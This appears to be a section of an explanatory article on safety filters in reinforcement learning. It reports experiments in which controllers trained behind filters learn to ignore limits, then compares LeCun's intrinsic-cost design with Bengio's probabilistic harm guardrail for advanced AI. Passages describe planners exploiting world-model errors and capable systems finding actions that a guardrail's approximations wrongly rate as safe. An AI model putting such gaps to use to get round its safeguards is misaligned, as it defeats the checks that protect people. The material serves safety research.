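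Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found an even larger effect with a simulated drone that had to follow a figure-eight. The permitted area was 5% smaller than the figure, so following it exactly would break the limits. Some controllers trained with a safety filter and received a penalty proportional to the square of each correction it made. The return measured only how closely the drone followed the path, and its maximum was 250.

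| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter and no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With the two smaller weights, the controllers had learned to ignore the limits and could also hardly follow the path without the filter's corrections. With the larger weights, they could follow the path without the filter, but every type of controller still broke the limits once the filter was removed. A controller can therefore seem independent of its filter when judged by its return and still be unsafe without it.

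Penalising corrections works because it restores the differences in reward that the filter hides. Unlike a failure penalty, it also lets the program learn from each correction without crashing. Markgraf and colleagues tried it on four simulated tasks. With one common learning method, it greatly improved performance on a pendulum and a drone, slightly improved it on a heating system, and slightly worsened it on a navigation task where the best route runs close to obstacles.

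Another approach trains the controller to imitate the filter. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) adds a term that pulls each proposal towards its corrected version. This also helps the filter, whose calculations become less accurate when it has to change an action a lot.

A controller that learns to avoid a safety filter's corrections also learns the filter's mistakes. If the filter wrongly blocks a safe shortcut, the controller learns not to propose it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) proves safety guarantees for a method that penalises blocked actions, and finds that the method's performance is limited only by how often the filter would interfere with the best controller.

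Yang and colleagues intend the filter to be temporary, because a humanoid robot has limited computing power and noisy sensors. They train with both a filter and a reward based on the barrier function, then remove the filter. They report that a real humanoid robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without it. This shows that a controller can learn useful safe behaviour from a filter, but removing the filter also removes the safety guarantee.

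Adding a filter only after training also causes problems. In the drone experiment, doing so reduced the return from 222.1 to 200.2. The controller can keep outputting actions that the filter blocks, which makes the machine move jerkily.

Wu and colleagues studied the same problem in a game between two simulated four-legged robots. Each robot tries to reach the other's end of a small field and loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Controllers trained with a learned filter in place won 76.5% of games and avoided violations in 90.0%, compared with 52.8% and 75.9% for controllers trained with a failure penalty. Adding the same filter to the penalty-trained controllers after training raised their share of games without violations to 89.2%, but their win rate only to 53.5%.

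In a version with one attacker and one defender, adding a filter did more harm. Controllers trained with episodes ending at each violation won 68.1% of games without a filter and 46.0% with one. Wu and colleagues conclude that a controller should train and operate with the same filter. Their experiment shows that training behind a filter improves play. Because they did not test their own controllers without the filter, it is unclear whether this training teaches the robot to avoid failure.

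The evidence supports the argument when the task rewards dangerous behaviour and corrections carry little or no penalty, but it does not justify giving up filters. However, the 2022 study found that penalising violations, with no filter during training, was the most effective approach overall. It recommended a filter with a penalty for interventions only if the machine has to stay safe while it learns.

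### Two proposals for advanced AI

Researchers disagree in a similar way about how to make much more capable AI systems safe. In his 2022 position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, Yann LeCun puts the safeguard inside the objective. His proposed system would use a world model to predict the results of possible actions and choose the plan with the lowest total cost. Part of the cost comes from an *intrinsic cost module*, which the designers hard-wire and training can't change. In a robot, this module might respond to dangerous heat or a low battery. A separate, trainable module learns to predict future intrinsic costs.

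One advantage of putting safety in the objective is that the system would look for another way to do its task when a plan is harmful, instead of proposing the plan and having a filter block it. LeCun also argues that the intrinsic cost must stay fixed so that the system's behaviour can't drift as it learns. Since the planner uses this cost to choose its actions, removing this cost would be harder than removing an external filter.

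However, the total cost in LeCun's design is a weighted sum, so a harm term in it works like a failure penalty. If the term's weight is finite and some risk is unavoidable, a large enough benefit can outweigh the penalty. The design also includes a module that adjusts the weights to suit the situation, so hard-wiring the cost terms doesn't fix their priority.

A planner that searches widely is likely to find the world model's mistakes. If the model wrongly predicts that one in every 1,000 harmful plans is harmless, a planner that considers 10,000 harmful plans will find about ten that look safe. It may well choose one of them if ignoring the harm makes the task easier.

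Yoshua Bengio and colleagues put the safeguard outside the system that acts. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), they propose a guardrail that estimates the probability that an action will cause harm and rejects the action if the estimate is too high. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes that these estimates could come from a "Scientist AI", which would be trained to explain and predict events and would have no goals of its own.

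The guardrail has to allow for uncertainty about how the world works. For each theory, it multiplies the probability that the theory is true by the probability of harm that the theory predicts, then uses the harm estimate from the theory with the highest product. Suppose one theory is 90% likely and predicts a one in 100,000 chance of harm, while another is 10% likely and predicts a 5% chance. The products are 0.000009 and 0.005, so the guardrail uses the second theory's estimate of 5%. With a limit of 1%, it rejects the action, although the average chance of harm is only about 0.5%.

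The 2024 paper proves that, with enough independent observations, this estimate is at least as high as the true chance of harm if the true theory is among those considered. The guardrail could also check a system whose own objective is badly wrong, which an intrinsic cost can't do. Like a constraint, the guardrail has a limit that directly specifies the acceptable risk.

The objections resemble those to other filters. Rejecting an action is safe only if doing nothing is safe, and an aircraft in a narrow valley cannot safely do nothing. The small risks the guardrail allows can also add up over many actions, as they did with the delivery robot's shortcuts. A cautious guardrail may block useful actions because of theories that turn out to be false. No computer could evaluate every theory about the real world, so the guardrail would have to rely on approximations. A capable system might then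 find actions that the approximations wrongly rate as safe.

Both proposals depend on recognising failure. LeCun's cost module has to detect harm in the world model's predictions, and Bengio's guardrail needs a definition of harm and at least one plausible theory that predicts it. The guardrail has an advantage in unfamiliar situations, because a single plausible theory can be enough to block an action. But it lets a harmful action through if the definition omits that kind of harm or no theory predicts it. Nakamura and colleagues trained their filter on 150 recordings of spilled sweets, and it still failed with a stiffer bag. A catastrophe that has never happened provides no recordings for training or testing a safeguard.
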